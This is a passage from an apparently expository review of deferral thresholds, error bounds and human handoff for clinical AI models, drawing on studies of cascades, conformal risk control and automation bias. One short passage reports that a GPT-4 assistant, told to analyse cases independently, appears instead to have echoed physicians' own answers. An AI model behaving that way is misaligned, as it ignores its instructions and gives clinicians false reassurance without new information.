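Li ran Gemma without examples and with its reasoning mode off. A larger model trained for the task, or allowed to reason, might have corrected many more mistakes. The experiment shows that these two models were a poor match for a cascade, and that a learned rule could not make up for the poor match.

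### When confidence is a good enough guide

In some settings, a plain confidence threshold works very well without any learning. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested this with the computer game Doom. Small models chose commands, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and could defer to Qwen3.6, a larger model that reasons before it answers. On each of the 600 test questions, a command counted as right if it matched a rule-based program's choice.

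The base version of Laya, a small model, answered 56% of questions correctly, and the larger model answered 69% correctly. When the larger model took the 30% of questions on which Laya was least confident, their combined accuracy was 75%, while random deferral would have given about 60%. Two other small models were slightly more accurate than Laya, at 59% and 60%, but gained nothing over random deferral.

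The difference came from how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Laya had an AUROC of 0.89, while the other two models had AUROCs of about 0.6. Across nine small models, each tested with the options in two orders, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain over random deferral was 0.87. Accuracy can therefore be the wrong measure for choosing the first model in a cascade.

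Laya's confidence helped predict whether its answers were right only because it varied with the kind of question. Confidence was high in fights, where Laya was nearly always right, and low at exits, where Laya was always wrong. Among questions of the same kind, its AUROC was 0.52, no better than chance. Such a signal is useful as long as the mix of cases stays the same, but it would be little help in a service that handles only one kind of case.

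Bailo picked Laya and the 30% rate after seeing the results, so he repeated the choice on half of the games and measured the gain on the other half. The cascade still beat random deferral by 13 percentage points. It beat the better of the two models alone by 5 points, but the interval ran from −12 to 11, so it may be no more accurate than the larger model, although it calls that model far less often.

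Although answers to individual questions improved, no version of the system reached the exit in 33 games. The larger model often reasoned for so long that the situation had changed by the time its plan began, and its plans covered no more of the map than a fixed instruction to explore did.

Medical exam questions have been harder for cascades. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answer first and an 8-billion-parameter one take over when confidence was low. They measured confidence with a version of P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, and calibrated it on 100 labelled questions. Either model could supply this probability. Asking the large model only to judge an answer takes much less computation than having it write out its own reasoning.

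Each cascade's score is the percentage by which its accuracy gain per unit of extra cost exceeded the gain from switching to the large model for every question. A score of zero means that sending randomly chosen questions to the large model would have gained as much accuracy for the same money. When the large model judged the small model's answers, the cascade scored 118% on easy school science questions and 38% on harder ones. On two sets of medical exam questions it scored 6% and −4%, with standard errors of 9 to 10 points, so there was no detectable benefit. When the small model judged its own answers, the score was slightly negative on all four sets.

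Fanconi and van der Schaar used confidence to set the probability of deferring each question, which may have hidden some of the benefit. A strict threshold would have made fuller use of a good signal. But the same method produced large gains on school science questions, so the confidence signal itself was probably weaker on the medical ones.

They also tested a version that could pass a question to a human expert and adjusted its thresholds as the expert's answers came in. They scored it on a combination of errors, computing cost and a fixed charge for each human answer. Over 1,000 questions, it did better than either model alone on one medical set, but not clearly better on the other. They attribute the weaker result to poor confidence estimates. None of these experiments used a pair of current leading models on ordinary patient records, so a hospital considering a cascade would need to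 test its own pair of models on its own cases.

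## Setting a threshold for a stated error rate

After choosing its models and a confidence signal, a hospital has to set a threshold for accepting answers. If it wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, a threshold of 95% confidence won't guarantee that, because confidence can be far from accuracy, as it was for the text model in *OmniMed-Jev*. The hospital therefore needs to count errors on cases with known answers. Because it has a limited number of these cases, it can show only that the error rate is probably below some level.

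### The procedure

1. Choose the highest tolerable selective risk, such as 5%, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it without knowing, such as another 5%.
2. Set aside labelled calibration cases that played no part in training the model or the deferral rule.
3. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the errors.
4. At each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
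5. Make each bound stricter to allow for the number of thresholds on the list.
6. Pick the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit, since it gives the highest coverage, and check it on cases that played no part in the earlier steps.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 calibration cases and five candidate thresholds. If it computes a separate 95% upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 25%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the hospital uses the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% by five and computing each bound with 99% confidence.

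| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.90 | 650 | 18 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 10.2% |

The hospital should set the threshold at 0.90, which accepts 65% of the answers. At 0.80 the observed error rate is also below 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 6.5%. If no threshold had qualified, the system would have to defer every case.

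The final check involves only one threshold, so an ordinary 95% bound is enough. If the rule accepted 660 fresh answers and 20 were wrong, the bound would be 4.4% and the threshold would pass. If the threshold failed, the hospital would need another fresh set of cases to test 0.95, because it would have used the first set to choose that threshold.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The bounds in the table come from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a rule accepts *n* answers and *x* of them are wrong. The true error rate may be higher than *x*/*n*, but the higher it is, the less likely so few errors become. The upper bound *b* is the error rate at which *x* or fewer errors would occur with probability *δ*:

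Σⱼ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *δ*, summing over *j* = 0, 1, …, *x*.

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers out of *n*, and *δ* is 0.05 for a 95% bound. If many hospitals each drew their own calibration cases and computed this bound, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true error rate.

The guarantee holds for any model and any confidence signal, provided that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases and that nobody used the errors on those cases to choose the threshold.

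Li reports two error counts for Fiorillo, his small model, without an interval for either. Among its 975 most confident answers, 25 were wrong, a rate of 2.6%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3.6%, so a reviewer who can tolerate at most 3% should not rely on this threshold. The 427 most confident answers contained no errors, and the same bound for them is about 0.7%.

### The rule of three

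When there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *b* the logarithm of 1 − *b* is about −*b*, so *b* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent cases contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For Li's 427 answers, 3/*n* is about 0.7%.

The rule is useful for judging small pilots. A system that makes no mistakes in 50 accepted answers could still have an error rate of 6%. The table shows how many accepted answers a hospital needs to bring the 95% bound down to a given limit.

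| Limit on the error rate | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

These are counts of accepted answers. At 50% coverage, the hospital would need to label about twice as many cases.

### Related cases and late choices

Li's bounds of 3.6% and 0.7% are too optimistic because the test questions are not independent. The 1,218 questions come from 333 articles, nearly four per article. One badly laid out results table could cause several errors, so 975 answers from shared articles provide less evidence than 975 from different articles would.

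We can estimate the size of this effect from Li's interval for overall accuracy, which was computed by resampling whole articles. The interval is about 15% wider than it would be if the questions were independent, which is equivalent to losing a quarter of them. If the accepted answers are equally related, the bounds rise to roughly 3.8% and 0.9%. A hospital faces the same problem when one patient contributes several cases, and the simplest remedy is to use one randomly chosen case per patient.

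Choosing a threshold after seeing the results causes a different problem. Li registered the 80% level in advance, and it covers the 975 answers in which the model was most confident. He appears to have picked the top 35%, or 427 answers, from the finished curve because it contained no errors. Any model that is right most of the time will have some errorless stretch at the top of its ranking, and the length of that stretch depends partly on luck. The results files give the curve at 20 levels of coverage. A Bonferroni correction for all 20 raises the bound for the 427 answers from 0.7% to 1.4%, and also allowing for shared articles raises it to about 1.8%.

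### Guaranteed-risk selection

Geifman and El-Yaniv used these bounds in an automatic search for a threshold, which they call selection with guaranteed risk. The algorithm sorts the calibration cases by confidence and computes the bound with the threshold at the middle case. If the bound is within the target, it tries a lower threshold to accept more cases; otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases take 13 steps, and the algorithm allows each step's bound one thirteenth of the acceptable chance of failure.

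With the chosen confidence level, the true selective risk is no higher than the computed bound. This guarantee holds even for a poor confidence signal, though coverage may then be low or the bound may exceed the target. Like the Clopper-Pearson bound, it assumes that cases are independent draws from one population. The published proof also treats each threshold as fixed, although the search uses the calibration labels to decide which threshold to try next. Listing the thresholds in advance avoids this problem.

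They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of images. They chose thresholds on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. With a target error rate of 1%, the network accepted 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and was wrong on 4.9%.

Selective risk on the test images stayed below the target every time, but the reported bounds seem too low. At the 1% target, the reported rates imply about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images. At the paper's stated 99.9% confidence, with the correction for 13 steps, the Clopper-Pearson equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. A team that uses the method should therefore recompute the bounds from its own counts.

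### Conformal methods

The methods so far limit the chance that a hospital's calibration set leads to a bad threshold. Conformal methods usually give a weaker guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the next case. Some hospitals could therefore exceed the target error rate, as long as others were far enough below it.

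The original method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Machcha and colleagues used it to produce their 90% shortlists for medical exam questions, setting aside 30% of the questions for calibration. Even when 90% of shortlists contain the right answer, the error rate among accepted answers can exceed 10%. Suppose a hospital accepts an answer only when it is the only one on the shortlist, which happens for 400 of 1,000 questions. About 100 of the 1,000 shortlists may omit the right answer. If all 100 are among the 400, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong.

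*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other losses that have an upper limit and never increase as the rule becomes more cautious. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives the false negative rate as an example, because adding findings to a list never increases the share of true findings that the list misses. The calibration cases and the next case must also be exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition.

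Suppose a hospital wants at most 2% of all cases to be both accepted and wrong, and it has 999 calibration cases. It adds one imaginary case and assumes the worst, that the rule accepts a wrong answer for it. At most 20 of the 1,000 cases may be accepted errors, and the imaginary case is already one. The hospital therefore chooses the lowest threshold at which the rule accepts no more than 19 wrong answers among the calibration cases.

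This works because the next patient's case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. If the hospital knew that patient's outcome, it could choose a threshold using all 1,000 cases. Assuming the worst about that outcome gives a threshold at least as strict, and a stricter threshold cannot increase the number of accepted errors. The next case therefore has at most a 2% chance of being accepted and wrong, on average. The 2% limit applies to all cases, so selective risk can be higher. At 40% coverage, 2% of all cases is 5% of the accepted ones.

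Selective risk does not meet the condition on the loss, because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If a rule accepts 100 answers and five are wrong, its selective risk is 5%. A stricter threshold that removes 20 right answers and no wrong ones raises the risk to 6.25%. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) notes that the original guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly, and he derives a version that covers such losses.

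With a target of *α*, he assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer that the rule accepts, 1 to a wrong answer that it accepts, and *α* to a deferred case. The average loss is at most *α* exactly when selective risk is at most *α*. The hospital picks the lowest threshold that meets this condition on its calibration cases. The expected loss on the next case can then exceed *α* by at most

2 × max(*α*, 1 − *α*) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1),

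where *n* is the number of calibration cases. *K* measures how unstable the threshold is. It is the largest number of places the threshold can move in the confidence ranking when one case is removed, and E[*K*] is its average over possible samples.

For a target of 5%, 999 calibration cases and an E[*K*] of 5, the excess is at most 0.95 percentage points. This is an average over all cases, including deferred ones, so it must be divided by coverage to give the excess among accepted answers. At 50% coverage that would be at most 1.9 points, and the hospital would have to aim for about 3% to guarantee 5%. The bound that Angelopoulos gives for accepted answers omits this division. He expects *K* to be small when the confidence signal ranks answers well, but a hospital has to estimate it by resampling its own data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

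### CERTA: replacing a model with its compressed version

In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) applied the threshold procedure to models compressed by storing their weights with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. For Qwen2.5-72B, compression reduced peak memory from 146 to 43 gigabytes, which could let a hospital run the model on one graphics processor instead of two. The compressed model sometimes gives a different answer from the original, so they use a method called CERTA to choose, case by case, whether to use its answer or defer to the original.

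Lazem and Teahan tested eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 2,500 decisions about 2,484 patients. For each decision, the model read part of a published case report and accepted or rejected a candidate finding or answer. They used half of the decisions for calibration and half for testing, with no patient in both halves.

The confidence signal was the gap between the compressed model's logits for "accept" and "reject". The acceptable overall chance of failure, 10%, was split equally across 50 candidate thresholds, so each Clopper-Pearson bound had to hold with 99.8% confidence. For Llama-3.3-70B, the lowest threshold that met a 5% disagreement target kept 1,048 of the 1,250 calibration decisions. Of those kept, 32 (3.1%) differed from the original model's, and the upper bound on the disagreement rate was 4.9%. On the test decisions, no model exceeded 3.9% disagreement at this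 target.

Disagreement was much higher among the rejections than overall. The table lists the models whose disagreement rate among rejections exceeded 5% when a single threshold covered both kinds of decision.

| Model | Rejections in calibration set | Disagreement among kept rejections, single threshold | Rejections kept with a separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 91 | 17.4% | None |
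| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 418 | 10.0% | 35.1% |
| MMed-Llama-3.1-70B | 145 | 6.1% | None |
| Mistral-7B | 660 | 6.1% | 80.6% |

OpenBioLLM-70B rejected so few candidates that its 17.4% error rate among rejections added only about one percentage point to its overall error rate. The 17.4% is imprecise because the test set had only about 80 rejections. Two other models exceeded the target error rate among their acceptances, at 6.9% and 5.2%. A wrong rejection discards a correct finding, and the loss may go unnoticed.

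Lazem and Teahan fixed this by giving acceptances and rejections separate thresholds, each with its own 5% limit. Testing twice as many thresholds halves the allowed chance that each bound fails, so each must now hold with 99.9% confidence. At that level, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7. Even with no disagreements, a model needs at least 135 calibration rejections to meet a 5% limit.

OpenBioLLM-70B had 91 and BioMistral-7B had four, so CERTA deferred all of their rejections to the original model. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B had 145, but too many of them disagreed with the original model and the best bound at any threshold was 8.4%, so CERTA deferred all of its rejections too.

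With separate thresholds, the share of all decisions deferred ranged from 1.1% for Qwen2.5-72B to 20.2% for MMed-Llama-3-8B. At a stricter target of 1%, CERTA deferred every decision for five of the eleven models and nearly half of all decisions for Qwen2.5-72B.

These figures use the same calibration decisions to place the thresholds and to compute the bounds, so they are not the formal guarantee. For the guarantee, Lazem and Teahan placed the thresholds with 250 decisions and computed the bounds on 996 others, one per patient. They also corrected for choosing between two compression methods. Most results changed little, but MMed-Llama-3-8B then had to defer all its rejections as well.

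CERTA limits how often the compressed model disagrees with the original, not how often it makes clinical errors. If the original is wrong on 10% of the decisions the compressed model keeps, and the two disagree on 5% of them, the compressed model could be wrong on up to 15%. The compressed model also reproduces most of the original's mistakes.

Those mistakes may have been common for some models in this study. The researchers had swapped a mismatched answer or category into about half of the candidates, which the models were meant to reject. The original BioMistral-7B accepted 94% of all candidates, so at least four in ten of its decisions were probably wrong. The compressed version still met the 5% target because it also accepted nearly everything.

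A separate test compared the models with human annotations of disease names. 4-bit compression changed F1 by 0.045 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. The share of a compressed model's answers that CERTA could use was only weakly related to how well that model kept its F1. No clinician judged whether the disagreements mattered for patients.

### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. A hospital can break that assumption without changing its model, for instance by opening a new clinic or buying a new scanner.

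Lazem and Teahan measured the effect of one such change by varying the share of rejections in their test data from 5% to 50% while keeping the thresholds fixed. With a single threshold, at least one of the eleven models exceeded the 5% target for disagreement at every mix they tried, and OpenBioLLM-70B rose to 9.5% when half of the decisions were rejections. With separate thresholds, no model exceeded 3.9%.

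Separate thresholds protect against a change in how often the model gives each answer, but only if each answer remains as reliable as before. A change in a disease's prevalence can alter that reliability. The table shows how much for the endoscopy networks of Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues. It holds sensitivity at 61.1% and specificity at 98.5%, their values on accepted images with new resolutions, and varies the share of abnormal images. The middle row uses the study's mix.

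| Abnormal images among those accepted | All accepted answers that are wrong | "Normal" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 36% | 14.8% | 18% |
| 60% | 24% | 37% |

A screening clinic where 5% of accepted images were abnormal could calibrate this rule and meet a 5% error limit. At a referral clinic using the same model and threshold, nearly a quarter of accepted answers could be wrong. A separate threshold for "normal" answers would not help if it were set at the screening clinic, because the error rate among those answers would rise from 2% there to 37% at the referral clinic.

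The images can also change. The endoscopy networks made no errors at familiar resolutions, but an upper bound on the error rate calculated from those results would have been far too low for new resolutions, no matter how many images were included.

Neither Li nor Machcha and colleagues tested calibration on a different kind of data, so their results don't show how their thresholds would perform elsewhere. A hospital should draw its calibration cases from the clinic where the rule will run, in the order that patients arrive, and set a separate error limit for each answer that could cause a different kind of harm. It will also need new labelled cases after release, because the original calibration set can't show whether the patients have changed.

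## Handing cases to clinicians

Once a hospital has set a threshold, it can estimate how well the rule and its clinicians would do together before anyone uses the system. It takes past cases that both the model and a clinician have answered, uses the model's answer where the rule accepts and the clinician's where it defers, and counts the errors. This assumes that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides exactly as she would if no AI existed. But she may know that the rule did not accept the model's answer, and she may see the model's answers to other questions about the same patient. If that changes her decisions, the estimate is wrong, and so is the reviewer's error rate used in the adjusted form of Chow's rule.

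### A test with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption with an online survey of 259 clinicians from nine US states. The survey was about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely each cause was and chose among the standard treatments, which are antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. The 45 cases came from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the causes.

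Jabbour and colleagues gave each clinician nine cases, the first three without AI. In the other six, a model scored each of the three causes from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you."

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. About 10% of the 28 withheld predictions were correct, compared with 91% of the other 107. No real deferral rule separates correct predictions from wrong ones this well, so the study tests how clinicians react to deferrals when the rule is nearly perfect. The table gives the results for the 28 withheld predictions.

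| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The three rows come from separate statistical models, so they do not combine exactly. Seeing the mostly wrong predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Withholding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its usual level but did not reduce missed treatment. An offline estimate would have put the missed-treatment rate at 31%, but the actual rate was 42%, about the same as when clinicians saw the mostly wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more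 harm than giving an unnecessary one.

The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but it could have come from tiredness rather than the AI, because the cases without AI always came first and missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups. The difference in unnecessary treatment is more reliable because it is between randomly assigned groups of clinicians. For overall accuracy, the paper compares each group only with the cases without AI, so it doesn't test whether withholding the predictions (55%) was better than showing them (50%).

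Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome and report that it followed the same pattern as treatment. Their main results exclude the 107 predictions that were mostly right, so they don't show how much the clinicians gained from those predictions. A hospital deciding whether to show predictions at all would need that figure too.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. To prevent this, everyone in that group had to tick a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept it in mind. Alternatively, the causes the model scored may have come to mind more easily than the one it left blank. This explanation applies only when a system shows some of its predictions about a patient and hides others.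 In an earlier study of wildlife conservation by Bondi and colleagues, people saw either the model's whole answer or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

Experience with AI may help clinicians when a model defers. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had used one, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Longer medical training did not reduce the effect. Missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter.

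Jabbour and colleagues also caution that clinicians may be more careful with real patients than in an online survey, and that proper training with the tool might have prevented some of the errors. But a hospital should expect worse results than theirs in one respect, because a real rule would let some wrong predictions through and hide many right ones that could have helped.

### Whether to say that the model abstained

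The study had no group in which predictions were withheld without telling the clinicians, so its results cannot show whether the message itself changed their decisions. Such a group would also be hard to arrange, because a clinician who usually sees three scores will notice when one is missing, and a clinician who receives only deferred cases knows they were deferred.

If clinicians read every case anyway, a hospital can hide the AI's result from them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This kept the first two readings free of automation bias. But the arrangement doesn't save reading time, which is usually the purpose of a deferral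 rule.

### Guided deferral

Another option is to show the clinician the model's conclusion and the reasons for it. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call this guided deferral. Their 13-billion-parameter language model reads reports of spinal MRI scans and looks for three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the lower spine. For each one, it writes the best reason to think the narrowing is present, the best reason to think it isn't, a conclusion and a probability. A probe on the model's internal activations gives a second probability. The system averages the two probabilities to get its answer and uses the probe alone to decide which cases to defer.

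Strong and colleagues tested the guidance on the 30 most uncertain of 540 predictions, with 20 biomedical researchers as participants, none of them a spine specialist. Participants read each report and answered before seeing any guidance. The guidance appeared only if their answer differed from the model's, and they could then keep their answer or change it. All 20 were more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply deferring to it.

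The benefit is harder to attribute to the written reasons, because the pilot had no group that was told of the disagreement but given no reasons. The questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who learned that the model disagreed already knew its answer, and a second look alone may have corrected some mistakes. The procedure also didn't correct errors that the participant and the model shared, because they agreed and the participant moved on without a second look. The model is least certain on deferred cases, so its agreement there is weak evidence that an answer is right.

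The main risk of guidance is anchoring, or staying too close to the first opinion one sees. Strong and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians about it. Their pilot limited the risk by having participants answer before they saw the guidance, so its results don't support showing guidance from the start. The participants also had more to gain from guidance than a spine specialist would.

Guidance can persuade clinicians even when its reasoning is unsound. In the paper's example, the model gives a 60% probability of foraminal stenosis, a narrowing of the opening where a nerve leaves the spine. It gives one reason in favour, that the report describes such a narrowing pressing on a nerve, and one against, that the report doesn't mention foraminal stenosis by name. The reason against concerns only the wording, but the prompt always requires one reason on each side, and a busy clinician may give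 them equal weight.

Guided deferral shows clinicians the answers that the system in Jabbour and colleagues' study withheld. The risk depends on how often those answers are right. In that study about nine in ten were wrong, and showing them did clear harm. An ordinary rule defers many cases that the model answers correctly, such as 221 of the 300 deferred cases in the invented example used earlier. Before a hospital decides to show the model's answers, it should therefore find out how often the model is right on deferred cases and how often its clinicians are right on the same cases without help.

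### Who sees the case first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two possible orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. The physicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first answered using only conventional resources, such as medical databases, and then received the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two opinions. Physicians graded all the answers without knowing who had written them.

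Physicians who used the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who used it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that used the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

This favours showing the AI's answer first, but the AI in the trial outperformed the physicians, so relying on it usually helped them. The paper reports the AI's score on its own as 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The model is least reliable on deferred cases, so relying on it there would help less and could do harm. Having the clinician answer first is safer for these cases until someone tests both orders on them.

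If the clinician answers first, the system must hide her answer from the model. In the second group, the physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues suspected from the transcripts that it had not. An AI that echoes the clinician makes her more confident without giving her new information. Running the model before the clinician answers, and storing the result, avoids this problem.

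### How many cases reviewers can take

A threshold chosen for its error rate also determines how many cases clinicians review. In the earlier example with a 5% limit on errors, the hospital set its threshold at 0.90 and accepted 65% of answers. With 200 cases a day, it would send 70 to clinicians. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each case, so 70 reviews would take nearly 13 hours. Simpler cases would take less time, but the hospital also needs time to check a sample of the answers it accepts.

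Suppose the clinicians have only eight hours, enough for 43 cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would reduce the reviews to 40 a day, but the upper bound on the error rate would rise from 4.7% to 6.5%, which is over the limit. The hospital would have to find more reviewers, accept a higher limit or get a better model. Otherwise, deferred cases will wait, and some patients will get treatment late.

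It could also rank each day's cases by confidence and defer the 43 least certain. Strong and colleagues picked the cases for their pilot in a similar way. Deferring a fixed number keeps the workload steady but lets the error rate vary. On a day with many difficult cases, the system would accept answers it would normally defer, and nobody could tell from the number of reviews.

### Asking for more information

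Some cases are uncertain only because a fact is missing, such as whether the patient smokes. Deferring such a case uses a clinician's time on a question the model could have asked. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* applies the same idea to models that answer questions about medical images. They may request clarification when an image or its text is corrupted, and they abstain when the input is fine but the answer is still uncertain.

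In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested how well language models choose among diagnosing, asking and deferring. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients four times, with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence shown, which made 200 situations. They did not tell the models how much evidence was hidden. A model that chose to ask then saw a list of the remaining questions. It picked one, received the recorded answer and then had to diagnose or defer.

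Given the same evidence, at least two of the three models made different choices in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence was already on the screen, Qwen 3.8 27B still requested more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A hospital that switched models but kept the same instructions could therefore send a very different number of cases to its clinicians.

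Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen's questions were useful. In 105 situations where it asked a question and evidence remained, they compared the item it had chosen with one picked at random. Qwen then gave a diagnosis in 68% of situations after its own question and 57% after a random one, a difference that may be due to chance. Those diagnoses were right 65% and 67% of the time, respectively. Choosing its own question may therefore have made Qwen more likely to diagnose, but its diagnoses were no more accurate.

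They also ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. Their figures imply these counts.

| Options | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 |

Yang and Wu call this a trade-off between safety and autonomy, because wrong diagnoses on the cases with full evidence fell by 14 percentage points. Over all 200 situations, however, the version that could ask did worse on both usual measures, with coverage falling from 69% to 54% and selective risk rising from 23% to 28%.

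Part of the lost coverage comes from the test itself, since in 25 of the 92 cases without a diagnosis, the model requested evidence when none was left. A real system could tell the model that it had all the evidence. The errors are more worrying because, by the same figures, 25 of the 30 wrong diagnoses came after a question, so Qwen often made a diagnosis too soon, based on one more answer. A system that asks questions should therefore apply its confidence threshold again after each reply. The study can't show how often asking was the right choice, because nobody had labelled the best action for each situation.

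A model can also wait for information that someone else is gathering. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow the conversation between emergency responders and a patient. After every two utterances, the model either names a diagnosis or waits. The paper calls waiting "defer", although the case doesn't pass to anyone else.

The training data gave the right diagnosis for each conversation but not the moment when it became clear. To estimate that moment, the researchers had a diagnosis model try eight times at each point in the conversation. They took the earliest point from which at least six of the eight attempts were right all the way to the end, ignoring the opening exchanges. They then refined the small model by reinforcement learning. One of its rewards was 1 for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never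 giving one. If the first diagnosis is right with probability *p*, this reward alone favours diagnosing over staying silent when

*p* − 4.5(1 − *p*) > −1.5,

which means when *p* is above 55%. Two other rewards, for early and for consistent diagnoses, also affect when the model commits.

On 60 transcripts of simulated emergencies, the model's first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time and came, on average, after 22% of the conversation. On 69 interviews about patients' medical histories, its first diagnosis was right 51.2% of the time.

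One clinician reviewed the model's behaviour in the 60 emergencies and judged it helpful in 35, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. The clinician could see the correct diagnoses, which may have affected these ratings. In 11 of the 25 cases that were not helpful, the clinician's main complaint was a wrong diagnosis. In the other 14, the model committed to a diagnosis at the wrong time, never committed to one or changed its answer after committing. Accuracy alone is therefore an incomplete measure of a system that also determines when to give a diagnosis. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the model's suggestions would improve a clinician's decisions during a real emergency.

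### From simulation to randomised trials

Most evidence on learned deferral to clinicians still comes from offline estimates. An influential example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023. It uses a predictive model's disease score for each patient and learns from past cases with known outcomes at which scores clinicians' readings were more reliable than the model. It sends new cases with those scores to a clinician and leaves the rest to the model. Unlike the method of Liu and colleagues, which used no doctors' answers, CoDoC can learn where clinicians do well. But the clinicians in its evaluation read their cases without knowing about any deferral rule, so the results assume that they would perform the same under one, which Jabbour and colleagues questioned.

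The evidence from breast screening is much stronger, though it is for a simpler rule. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

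Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between a screening that did not detect them and the next one due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so the AI group narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

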